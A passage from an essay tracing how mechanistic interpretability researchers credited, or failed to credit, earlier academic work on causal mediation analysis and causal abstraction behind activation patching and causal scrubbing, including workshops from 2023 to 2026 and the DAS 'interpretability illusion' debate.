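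The academics responded formally in an article by Geiger and his co-authors, which treats causal scrubbing as one more method within causal abstraction. The article makes clear how they see the relationship between the methods, but it doesn't establish who discovered what, because a general theory can include a method that someone else invented separately.

### Complaints from academics

The forum discussion stayed fairly technical, but some academics were blunter on social media. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their posts from 2023 and 2024. Yonatan Belinkov, who had co-written the 2020 mediation study, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's internal representations as important work. But he complained that it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines.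 Leaving out better baselines affects more than credit, because a new method looks stronger when researchers compare it with weak alternatives.

Michael Saxon wrote of a group of language model researchers who "don't meaningfully engage" with work from ACL venues. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2024, Tim Davidson found it amazing and concerning to watch mechanistic interpretability researchers rediscover curved and looped structures in representations, and he recommended earlier work that would let them skip some steps. Yoav Artzi commented more mildly that a result on word meanings reminded him of a 2014 paper. He thought current models probably did the same thing much better, but that the ability was likely not new.

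These posts show that the irritation went well beyond one or two people, but not how common the problem was, because Saphra and Wiegreffe chose posts that illustrated a clash between the communities and themselves belong to the one that was complaining. The posts they describe in any detail concern probing, representations and word meaning, not causal scrubbing or activation patching. Their paper's clearest claim of priority on the causal methods is a footnote correcting Nanda's attribution of activation patching. The people who pressed the causal scrubbing authors about Geiger in 2022 and 2023 were readers of the safety forums.

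### Shlegeris's verdict on causal scrubbing

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later reviewed causal scrubbing under the original post. He still thought it was a solid intellectual contribution and offered the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation explains. But he considered its overall impact somewhat low, and thought it had mainly produced negative results. The tests had shown that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. The obvious explanation of them recovered only 35% of the model's performance and needed several additions to reach 86%. Results on the "Mary and John" circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* were mediocre. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months later, and Shlegeris wished it had never started.

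He blamed the lack of follow-up on how annoying the method was to implement and on potential users' incentives. He thought causal scrubbing made explanations look bad, and deservedly so, while few researchers in the field cared much about checking whether their explanations were faithful to the network. Another commenter replied that there had been some uptake on small models and that Jenner's closely related research was still active.

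Shlegeris did not discuss priority. He came nearest to it when he asked whether Redwood really had to invent "this whole recursive algorithm" or could have done something simpler. He concluded that nothing simpler would have given a single number for a whole explanation. Geiger's interchange intervention accuracy is the obvious comparison, because it is also a single number and is simpler to compute, although its early form averaged over swaps made one at a time. Shlegeris did not mention it. In an earlier comment, one of the method's authors had expressed a different regret, about having believed they knew how to interpret Redwood's number. Months after publishing, the author could not say whether a score of 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some details missing.

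## How did related-work sections change from 2023 onward?

In early 2023, a co-author on the causal scrubbing post told forum readers that the team had forgotten to cite Geiger and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper. That April, Redwood Research published a paper that carefully described the academic work on both causal abstraction and mediation analysis. Other forum and lab researchers began citing this work at about the same time. Some built on its definitions. Others mentioned it only as a source of other names for activation patching, and they did this more often with causal abstraction than with mediation analysis.

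### Path patching in Pearl's terms

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended path patching, which Wang and colleagues had introduced five months earlier. Goldowsky-Dill was also one of the eight causal scrubbing authors. In the extended version, a researcher can pick any set of routes from a network's input to its output as the important ones, then test that choice by feeding a different input into the remaining routes. If the choice is right, the output should not change.

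The paper's running example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its result to whatever it received:

A(x) = f0(x) + x

G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)

The input can reach the output unchanged, through f0 alone, through f1 alone, or through f0 and then f1. Treeification, the copying step from causal scrubbing, gives each of these four routes its own copy of the input:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

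Suppose f0 doubles its input and f1 triples it (the numbers are invented). An input of 1 gives an output of 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12, and an input of 2 gives 24. To test the claim that the route through both layers is unimportant, we set x₃ to 2 and leave the other copies at 1. The output becomes 3 × (4 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 18, but if the claim were true, it would have stayed at 12.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average this movement over many pairs of inputs and call the result the average unexplained effect. They compare it with the average total effect, which is the movement when every route receives the other input:

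proportion explained = 1 − unexplained effect / total effect = 1 − 6/12 = 50%.

They also say where these quantities come from. For claims about whole components, the swap measures what "the causal mediation literature" calls the natural indirect effect. For claims about routes, the patched output corresponds exactly to Pearl's path-specific effect, and they match his terms to theirs. They take the total effect from Pearl as well. Wang and colleagues had credited Vig and colleagues with the general approach but had not cited Pearl.

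The paper's main experiment then uses the measure to study induction heads in a small two-layer model. According to the usual explanation, one head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head uses those marks to find what followed the current word last time. The routes in that explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the effect. Adding routes through which other first-layer heads pass on a word from its own position raised this to 48.6%. Matching on several recent words raised it to 55.2%. Finally, allowing for a head that also tends to repeat earlier words, whatever came before them, raised it to 73.5%.

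Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues go through the academic papers one at a time in their related-work section. They write that Vig and colleagues intervene on the components that should matter, while path patching intervenes on the parts that should not. Geiger's interchange interventions act on components rather than paths, but are more detailed because they include a claim about what each component means. The 2021 causal abstraction paper looks for sets of inputs on which an explanation holds perfectly, which avoids having to measure an approximate fit but covers very few inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also discuss a 2021 study by Finlayson and colleagues, who patched GPT-2 and other models to see how the models make verbs agree with their subjects.

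Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare path patching with Geiger's work, whereas the causal scrubbing post had made this sort of comparison only with causal tracing. This may be the correction that the causal scrubbing team had promised, since the timing fits and the two texts share an author. If so, it was only partial, because they describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing and leave the closer match, between causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, to others. The current version of the paper also cites work that came out after the paper first appeared, so some of the comparisons may have been added after April.

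### Two more corrections

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits, which researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm works backwards from a network's output. It replaces the value of one connection at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found.

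Any such search has to choose a value to substitute for the original activation. Conmy and colleagues report that some projects use zeros and others use averages, and that Geiger and colleagues prescribed interchange interventions in 2021. Conmy and colleagues cite the causal scrubbing post here for its argument against zeros and averages. This puts the credit in the right order, which the post had not done, although Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both. The paper first appeared in April 2023, but the current version cites work from that October, so the passage may date from any point in between.

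In his 2022 glossary, Nanda credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues. He corrected this in *Attribution Patching*, a long post from early 2023, where he names the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues as the earliest work of the kind he has seen and says that Pearl's work heavily inspired it. He adds that he first came across the method in the paper by Meng and colleagues, which probably explains the glossary entry.

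He describes Vig and colleagues' work accurately enough to be useful, matching their indirect effect to patching in one direction and their direct effect to patching in the other. He makes small mistakes, giving the title as "Neural MLP" instead of "Neural NLP" (an MLP is a common type of network layer) and changing the man in their worked example to a doctor.

Nanda calls the overview of earlier work in *Attribution Patching* "brief and incomplete", and it omits causal abstraction. He describes causal scrubbing as "activation patching on steroids" and presents it as an extension of work by Wang and colleagues. *Attribution Patching* also appeared on the Alignment Forum, where newcomers could now learn from it who had first patched language models, but not that causal scrubbing had an academic precedent.

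### Noise or a second prompt?

Which earlier work researchers credit for a method can affect how they use it, because earlier researchers corrupted prompts in different ways. Meng and colleagues added noise, while Vig and colleagues replaced key words with comparable ones, as in changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of corruption method matters in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

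The choice of corruption method can change the results of patching. One experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, in line with what Meng and colleagues had reported about where models store facts. With replaced words, the peak almost disappeared. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. On the "Mary and John" task, the two methods identified different attention heads as important.

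Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the correct name give it 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. The researchers restored the clean outputs of an earlier group of heads, which normally direct the copying heads' attention. This recovered the whole gap in the score after a word replacement (a ratio of 1.04) and about half of it after noise (0.49).

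They recommend replacing words rather than adding noise whenever the task permits, but they don't dismiss others' results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. Still, the glossary's author had used it to direct beginners to the noise version a year before advising against that version.

Their own citations are uneven. In the related-work section they call activation patching "a variant of causal mediation analysis" and cite both Vig and Pearl. In the abstract they give "interchange intervention" as another name for patching but cite only Vig and colleagues. They cite Geiger's papers elsewhere, in lists. The two names describe the same swap, but treating them as synonyms leaves out the causal model that Geiger and colleagues use the swap to test.

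### Mediation analysis as a diagnostic tool

The most thorough history is in *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from a Google DeepMind team that includes Nanda. The paper studies attribution patching, the shortcut that Nanda's post had introduced. Ordinary patching requires a separate run of the network for every component, which is impractical in a model such as Chinchilla 70B, where a prompt of 1,024 word-pieces involves 2.7 billion neuron values. Attribution patching estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a component's value by the slope of the score at that point. It covers every component with two forward passes through the network and one backward pass.

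The shortcut sometimes misses important components, and the team used mediation analysis to explain one reason. A component's total effect is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. This is a tenth of the true total, so the component falls far down the ranking.

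To fix this, they repeat the estimate many times, blocking the slope through a different layer each time so that the two parts no longer cancel, and then average the sizes of the results. They checked the explanation on the three neurons that this remedy helped most. The ratio of direct to total effect, which is ten in the example above, was 5.35 and 12.2 for two of the neurons, against a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain that case.

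In their related-work section, Kramár and colleagues present activation patching as an application to neural networks of ideas from Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001). In a separate paragraph on causal abstraction, they explain that they want to find a network's important components, without interpreting them or grouping them into higher-level variables. They refer readers to the forum comparison by Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev for how the frameworks agree and differ, but date it to 2022 instead of 2023.

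### A list of citations that lost Pearl

After crediting the statisticians, Kramár and colleagues said that researchers had used activation patching widely, and listed 22 works. A month later, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) made the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and listed 24 works, 20 of which were also in the earlier list. The other four were three papers by Geiger and his co-authors and the causal scrubbing post.

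Nanda co-wrote both texts, but the guide has no related-work section, so its citations serve a different purpose. The DeepMind paper distinguishes causal abstraction from patching and explains how their aims differ. The guide cites Geiger's papers as three more examples of "variants of this technique", and gives interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as two other names for it. Pearl, Robins and Greenland no longer appear in the guide's references.

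They would have been relevant. The guide's central lesson is that patching a clean value into a corrupted run is not the mirror image of patching a corrupted value into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. Let each component be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| How C combines them | Clean A put into the corrupted run | Corrupted A put into the clean run |
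|---|---|---|
| C is 1 if A and B are both 1 | C stays at 0 | C falls from 1 to 0 |
| C is 1 if A or B is 1 | C rises from 0 to 1 | C stays at 1 |

In the first case only the second experiment shows that A matters, and in the second case only the first experiment does. The guide describes the first experiment as a test of whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour and the second as a test of whether it is necessary. These are the two opposite natural indirect effects of mediation analysis. The explanation is clear and correct, and a beginner may well find it easier than Pearl's, but it doesn't indicate that statisticians have a theory of the same thing. The guide refers readers to an online course and Nanda's glossary for a general introduction.

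*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) had already covered earlier work briefly. It says that earlier researchers used activation patching under various names, gives three of those names with a citation each (Geiger, Vig and Meng), and adopts the terminology of Conmy and colleagues. It also borrows do-notation from causal theory, in which do(E = e) means that someone has set E to the value e rather than merely observed it. This is all accurate, but it doesn't explain what the other papers contain. BlackboxNLP, the NLP community's own workshop, published the paper in 2024 despite its brief treatment of the academic work.

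### Who gets the credit in 2025 and 2026?

More recent descriptions of activation patching differ widely in whom they credit. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls it a technique "introduced in the mechanistic interpretability literature". That is true if the phrase covers any causal study of a network's internals, but not if it covers only work by the community that formed around the Circuits articles.

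*reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for examining reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training. It credits activation patching to "Heimersheim et al." and "Syed & Nanda, 2024". The second citation looks like a mixture of two author lists and was probably not copied from a title page, since Heimersheim wrote the 2024 guide with Nanda, and Syed wrote his paper with Rager and Conmy. If the first citation refers to the guide, it leads readers to Vig and Geiger, who appear in the guide's long list, but not to Pearl.

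*PatchLens* (November 2026) adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts. It says that activation patching "applies causal mediation analysis", and defines it as setting an intermediate variable to the value it would have taken under a different input. This definition explains the idea behind the natural indirect effect in plain words and includes a reference.

Some researchers now treat the method as standard. An appendix to *Weight Patching* (2026) calls swapping values between a clean and a corrupted prompt the "conventional setting", then describes a variant that carries values from a specialized model into the base model it came from, on the same input. Authors usually stop citing the founders of a method once it is widely known, and few people now cite anyone for the t-test. Some of the sparser citations in 2026 may reflect the method's familiarity rather than neglect.

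### Ten texts compared

The table below classifies ten of these texts by how they cite the academic work. "Uses" means the text takes a definition, measure or procedure from that work, or explains specifically how its own method matches or differs from it. "Names" means the text only cites the work as a source, synonym or example. For texts from 2025 and 2026, the table covers only the passage that introduces activation patching.

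| Date | Text | Type | Mediation analysis | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Nanda, *Attribution Patching* | Post | Uses (related work) | Absent from related work |
| April 2023, later revised | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Paper | Uses (method, related work) | Uses (related work) |
| April 2023, later revised | Conmy and colleagues | Paper | Uses (method, related work) | Uses (method) |
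| September 2023 | Zhang and Nanda | Paper | Uses (method, related work) | Names (abstract, lists) |
| 2023 | Syed and colleagues | Paper | Names (related work) | Names (related work) |
| March 2024 | Kramár and colleagues | Paper | Uses (method, related work) | Uses (related work) |
| April 2024 | Heimersheim and Nanda | Guide | Names (introduction) | Names (introduction) |
| June 2025 | *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* | Paper | Absent | Absent |
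| April 2026 | *reward-lens* | Paper | Absent | Absent |
| November 2026 | *PatchLens* | Paper | Uses (definition) | Absent |

This sample is small and hand-picked, and other readers might classify some of the entries differently. Zhang and Nanda are the hardest to classify. They count as using the mediation literature because they test and recommend the kind of prompt they credit to Vig and colleagues, although they don't use Pearl's formulas. The sample is also mostly papers and includes none of Anthropic's web articles, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's citation habits changed.

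Six of the ten texts use mediation analysis, and three use causal abstraction. This is partly because most of these researchers want to know which components matter rather than what they compute, so they have little need for causal abstraction. Kramár and colleagues give this reason for setting it aside, and it would have been a fair reason for several of the others. It would not justify leaving causal abstraction out of Nanda's account of causal scrubbing, because causal scrubbing tests claims about what components compute.

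The sample has one forum post, one guide and eight papers, which is too few posts to show much about how posts compare with papers in general. Nanda's post explains the work of Vig and colleagues more fully than the paper by Syed and colleagues does, so a text can explain earlier work well without being refereed. Conference papers announced on the forum don't always have their references included in the announcement. Kramár and colleagues posted their paper's abstract and a link on the Alignment Forum, and readers had to follow the link to learn about Robins and Greenland.

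The seven texts from 2023 and 2024 are also far from independent. Sixteen people wrote them. Nanda wrote or co-wrote four, and Conmy and Heimersheim two each. Stephen Casper, who had complained in February 2023 that safety researchers ignored outside work, gave feedback on three: the path patching paper and the papers by Conmy and colleagues and by Syed and colleagues. His influence is hard to judge, because he had also commented on the causal scrubbing post before it was published, and it mentioned neither Vig nor Geiger. The whole improvement in these seven texts could have come from a few people who learned the history in early 2023 and kept writing, without any change in what the wider community read.

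## What did the workshops of 2023 and 2024 bring together?

The workshops of 2023 and 2024 brought together researchers who had never read each other's papers. This could have spread knowledge of the causal literature beyond the few people who wrote the better related-work sections of those years.

The earliest of these meetings was a conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT on 6 and 7 May 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe list it both among the invitation-only events where forum researchers shared their work and among the meetings where established NLP researchers spoke. At least part of the programme concerned AI safety in general. Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe AGI*, called current alignment methods too "soft" and proposed technologies based on mathematical proof instead.

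### BlackboxNLP invites the other side

In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the 2020 mediation study, publicly asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit their work to ACL venues. He argued that even people who disagreed about methods would help the community grow by attending the same conferences. He was also one of the six organisers of that year's BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Singapore on 7 December. Its call for papers listed mechanistic interpretability among the topics (BlackboxNLP, 2023).

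BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023) reports that the workshop received 66 submissions and accepted 46, 29 as full papers and 17 as extended abstracts. The organisers chose eight papers for talks, including one by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg on how networks trained to predict sequences represent the world behind those sequences. Atticus Geiger co-wrote another of the eight, on how to test verbal explanations of neurons. Zhijing Jin gave an invited talk on causal methods in NLP, and one poster applied causal abstraction to arithmetic word problems. A forum researcher who came to hear Nanda's paper could therefore have met a good deal of the causal literature the same day.

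The day ended with an hour-long panel, which the printed programme lists without a title or names. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the organisers had invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to join the panel, which discussed the divide. They also report that Nanda conceded that researchers in his community had begun to submit papers to general machine learning conferences, but not to the specialised NLP tracks and workshops with similar aims. The ACL's policy on preprints had discouraged some of them, and the ACL has since changed it. Nanda belongs to the community that Saphra and Wiegreffe were criticising, so his agreement makes their account more credible.

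### Geiger speaks to a safety audience

Three days later, the AI safety organisation FAR AI opened an alignment workshop in New Orleans, just before the NeurIPS conference. FAR AI's *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) reports 25 lightning talks and 149 participants, from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geiger probably gave one of the lightning talks, since FAR AI published a recording of a short talk by him, but it dated the talk 9 December, the day before the workshop opened.

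In *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) defined the interchange intervention and told his listeners, "You also might know it as activation patching." He distinguished it from steering a network or jittering its activations.

He also described an extension of ordinary patching for variables that a network spreads across several neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one neuron holds a − b and a second holds a + b. On an input where a is 1 and b is 2, the neurons hold −1 and 3. On another input, where a is 5 and b is 1, they hold 4 and 6. We want to copy a from the second input into the first and leave b alone. Copying only the first neuron gives 4 and 3, which corresponds to a = 3.5 and b = −0.5, so both variables are wrong. Geiger's group instead rotates the pair of values into coordinates where a and b are separate, swaps a, and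 rotates back. The neurons then hold 3 and 7, which corresponds to a = 5 and b = 2, as intended. The researchers can find the rotation by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train networks, so they no longer have to guess where a variable is.

Some of the audience may already have known that the two names meant the same operation, since Zhang and Nanda had used both in an abstract that September. The rotation was a better reason to read Geiger's papers than the shared name, because it let people do something new. He also said, calling it a hot take, that everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within causal abstraction. He did not mention causal scrubbing or mediation analysis.

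### The ICML workshop of July 2024

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted the first in a series of academic workshops on mechanistic interpretability in Vienna on 27 July 2024. David Bau, a co-author of the causal tracing paper, gave the opening talk, and Chris Olah spoke remotely. Bau and Nanda had spoken at an alignment workshop about a week earlier, according to FAR AI's *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024).

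The workshop's website lists seven organisers, among them Geiger, Nanda and Lawrence Chan (ICML, 2024). Less than twenty months earlier, Chan had been the first author of the causal scrubbing post, which did not cite Geiger. (The conference programme entry, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* by Barez, Chan and colleagues, lists the other six organisers but omits Geiger, probably through a clerical error.) The panel was equally mixed, with Saphra, Geiger, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models.

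The organisers described the divide in their call for papers as "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", each with slightly different notation and terminology. Their description is milder than Saphra and Wiegreffe's and less exact, since many forum researchers worked in neither industry nor academia.

One of the suggested topics covers nearly the whole overlap. The organisers present activation patching as a family of methods that includes interchange interventions (citing Vig and Geiger), causal tracing, path patching and causal scrubbing, and ask about the strengths and weaknesses of each. Under another topic, they cite Geiger's 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues' paper and the causal scrubbing post as sources of competing tests for an explanation, and ask which tests the field should use. Chan, one of the organisers, had not included this comparison in his own post.

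In the list, the organisers mention neither mediation analysis nor Pearl, a familiar omission. They cite Vig and colleagues under interchange interventions, although that paper is about mediation analysis. Newcomers could use the references to find the first patching experiments on language models, but not the statistics behind them.

Nanda advertised the workshop on the Alignment Forum, so the call probably reached readers who had never opened an ACL paper. The organisers accepted 93 papers. They allowed unlimited pages for references, so lack of space was no reason to leave out a citation. But they also told authors that reviewers were not expected to read those pages, so a reviewer who knew the causal literature could still object to a missing citation but did not have to look for one.

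One paper that received an honourable mention at the workshop argued that researchers in the field overlook well-known pitfalls of counterfactual analysis when they reason about causes, according to the blogger fxnnxc's *Review on causality for mechanistic interpretability in ICML 2024*. The workshop therefore rewarded at least one author for using the older causal literature to raise objections.

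### Two more meetings in 2024

On 19 August, Bau and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had also helped to organise the ICML workshop, held a one-day meeting at Northeastern University in Boston. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) describes it as a workshop for researchers from universities and industry in the region. Students needed to submit only an abstract of up to 500 words, which could describe published work. The schedule lists Tegmark as moderator of a panel on keeping AI safe and Bau as moderator of another on the state of the field (NEMI, 2024). Bau's panel included Wattenberg, Byron Wallace and Belinkov, the BlackboxNLP founder who had invited the newcomers to his own workshop.

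That December, Geiger gave the opening invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop on intervening in large models. The programme NeurIPS published ends with a panel of Geiger, Nanda, Fernanda Viégas and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*. Geiger and Nanda had shared platforms before. The table below covers eight people across five of the meetings.

| Person | BlackboxNLP, December 2023 | ICML, July 2024 | New England, August 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2025 |
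|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger | Co-author of a talk | Organiser, panellist | – | Speaker, panellist | Organiser |
| Nanda | Co-author of a talk, panellist | Organiser | – | Panellist | Organiser |
| Chan | – | Organiser | – | – | Organiser |
| Wattenberg | Co-author of a talk | – | Speaker, panellist | – | Organiser |
| Bau | – | Speaker | Organiser, speaker | – | – |
| Belinkov | Organiser | – | Panellist | – | – |
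| Saphra | Programme committee | Panellist | – | – | – |
| Wiegreffe | Programme committee | – | – | – | Organiser |

These programmes mostly record contact between people who already knew of the other community. Hundreds of others attended, and some may have first heard of causal abstraction there, but we can't tell how many from a list of speakers.

### The series since then

The second workshop in the ICML series took place at NeurIPS on 7 December 2025. The organisers now included Wiegreffe and Stefan Heimersheim, Nanda's co-author on the patching guide. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put the attendance at more than 600. The organisers set up a public directory so that researchers could find each other beforehand, as they explained in *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

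The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had also tightened its standards for papers. Its *Reminder* (2025) welcomed replications and critiques, encouraged authors to release their code, and said the workshop would not accept work that played down significant limitations. The points it highlighted did not include engagement with earlier literature.

Another NeurIPS workshop was held on the same day to bring cognitive science into the study of AI models. Its organisers similarly complained that researchers had not widely adopted tools from cognitive science, partly because the two communities were separate.

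The organisers chose ICML 2026 in Seoul for the third workshop. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited papers on anything from new tools to theoretical foundations. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, roughly whether to settle for partial understanding that proves useful or to aim at reverse engineering a whole network. That dispute runs through the whole field, and neither side corresponds to the NLP community. In 2024 the organisers had given the split between communities as a reason to meet. By 2026 that split may have become less pressing, or they may have found the new debate more interesting.

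### Did meeting change what people cited?

The organisers do not credit any paper, citation or collaboration to these meetings in their programmes and announcements, and neither do Saphra and Wiegreffe in their history. This is only weak evidence that nothing came of the meetings, because authors seldom record where they first heard of a reference. But it means that the only evidence for the meetings' influence is the timing.

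The shared workshops seem to have resulted from contact between these researchers more than they caused it. Nanda's correction, the first version of the path patching paper and Jenner's first comments on the overlap all came before the MIT conference. The researchers had already found each other through papers, drafts and forum comments.

The April 2024 guide by Heimersheim and Nanda is more likely to reflect a workshop's influence. It took the DeepMind paper's list of patching work and added Geiger's papers. Nanda was organising the ICML workshop with Geiger at about that time, but the DeepMind paper had already discussed causal abstraction elsewhere, so he did not need a workshop to discover it.

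Contact between the communities also caused friction. *Mechanistic?* and a later survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), both date the clash to when mechanistic interpretability researchers began to engage with academia and NLP researchers started to complain that earlier work was being rediscovered. Such complaints can also improve citations, perhaps more than a friendly panel does, since an author who has been criticized in public has a strong reason to check the literature next time.

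NLP researchers joined the panels and committees of the new workshops, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that ACL venues, including BlackboxNLP, had struggled to attract alignment-forum researchers, who preferred machine learning conferences and their own workshops. In their slides for BlackboxNLP 2024, they wrote that these researchers "rarely attend" ACL venues "despite outreach". They give no attendance figures, and there were exceptions, such as Nanda's 2023 paper.

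Forum and lab researchers who submitted elsewhere mainly lost reviewers who knew the history of their methods. The 2023 BlackboxNLP programme committee included Saphra and Wiegreffe, who would have recognised activation patching as a method from 2020 and could have asked an author to say so. Other conferences have reviewers who know this history, but an author is less likely to get one. Even at BlackboxNLP the check was loose, as its acceptance of the paper by Syed and colleagues showed.

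## What did the two communities write together?

In New Orleans in December 2023, Geiger described distributed alignment search (DAS), his group's method for swapping a variable that is spread across several of a network's neurons. He had also helped three forum researchers write a warning about DAS, published a month earlier. Over the next two years, people from the two communities jointly produced a method for finding circuits, two surveys and a benchmark, which required them to agree on definitions.

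### The interpretability illusion

Unlike an ordinary patch, DAS changes a component only along a trained direction, a weighted mix of its neurons. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that patching along such a direction can produce the expected output by activating a normally unused pathway. Makelov and Lange did the work in the MATS training programme, and the three had posted an earlier version on LessWrong.

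Their toy example is a network that copies its input x through three internal units. The first unit holds x, the second always holds 0, and the third holds x. The output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

The first unit is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but never changes with the input. Only the third carries the input to the output. The units hold (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the input 5. Now we patch from the run on 5 into the run on 1, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The patch splits the first unit's change of 4 between them, so the units hold (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. That is the correct output for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit.

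Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in GPT-2 small. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to record whether "Mary" or "John" came first, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little to the task. The direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot reach the output. Such directions existed even when random numbers replaced the layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues still recommended searching with DAS in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, because it found a direction there that passed their further checks.

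Geiger contributed to both sides of the dispute. Makelov, Lange and Nanda thanked him for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative", and he is a co-author of the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR under the same title. In January 2024 he also co-wrote the rebuttal, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). His co-authors on the rebuttal were all at Stanford, and they thanked Makelov, Lange and Nanda for commenting on a draft.

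Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They first challenge the test for illusions. The test discards the part of a direction that cannot reach the output, patches along what remains, and counts a large loss of effect against the direction. Wu and colleagues apply it to the third unit alone, which is the obviously correct direction in the toy network. The output drops from 5 to 1.8, so the test rejects the correct direction.

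This counterexample is weaker than it looks. Discarding part of a direction shortens it, and a patch along a shortened direction moves the network only part of the way. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales the remainder to full length, and that this makes the loss even larger. Working through the numbers gives the opposite result:

| Direction patched | Output | After discarding the disconnected part | After also rescaling |
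|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit alone | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second units mixed | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With rescaling, both the correct direction and the supposedly illusory one pass the test. The toy network has a single output, which only one direction can affect, so the rescaled test patches along that direction regardless of which one it starts with. The example is too small to show whether the test works.

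Their broader argument doesn't depend on the example. A network's internal values vary with its inputs, and some of that variation is in directions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation can include those directions, so they consider the phenomenon common and harmless.

Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching along the MLP direction produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in the model's relative scores for the two names, which can be large without affecting the answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it loses about half its lead over the other name, but the model still gives the same answer. In a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single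 pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues considered overfitting.

The groups largely agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues searched for the name's position themselves, they got 70% agreement in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups could not settle how to describe the parts that cancel out. In the toy network, the total change of 4 splits into three perpendicular pieces: +4 from moving the first two units together, −4 from moving them in opposite directions, and +4 from the third unit.

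Makelov and colleagues conclude that the first two pieces are a by-product of linear algebra. They think it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain strong effects that cancel exactly. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which one can see as copying x in two ways. Both descriptions give the same output for every input and patch, so no experiment on the toy network can distinguish them. For real networks, the choice depends on whether neurons, heads and layers are natural boundaries. Makelov and colleagues assume that they are, but concede that their toy direction looks meaningful if one rotates the axes.

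### Sparse feature circuits

Two months after the rebuttal, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) combined tools from both communities. Samuel Marks, David Bau and Aaron Mueller were at Northeastern University, Yonatan Belinkov was at the Technion in Israel, and Eric Michaud was at MIT. Can Rager was an independent researcher who had written about attribution patching with Syed and Conmy.

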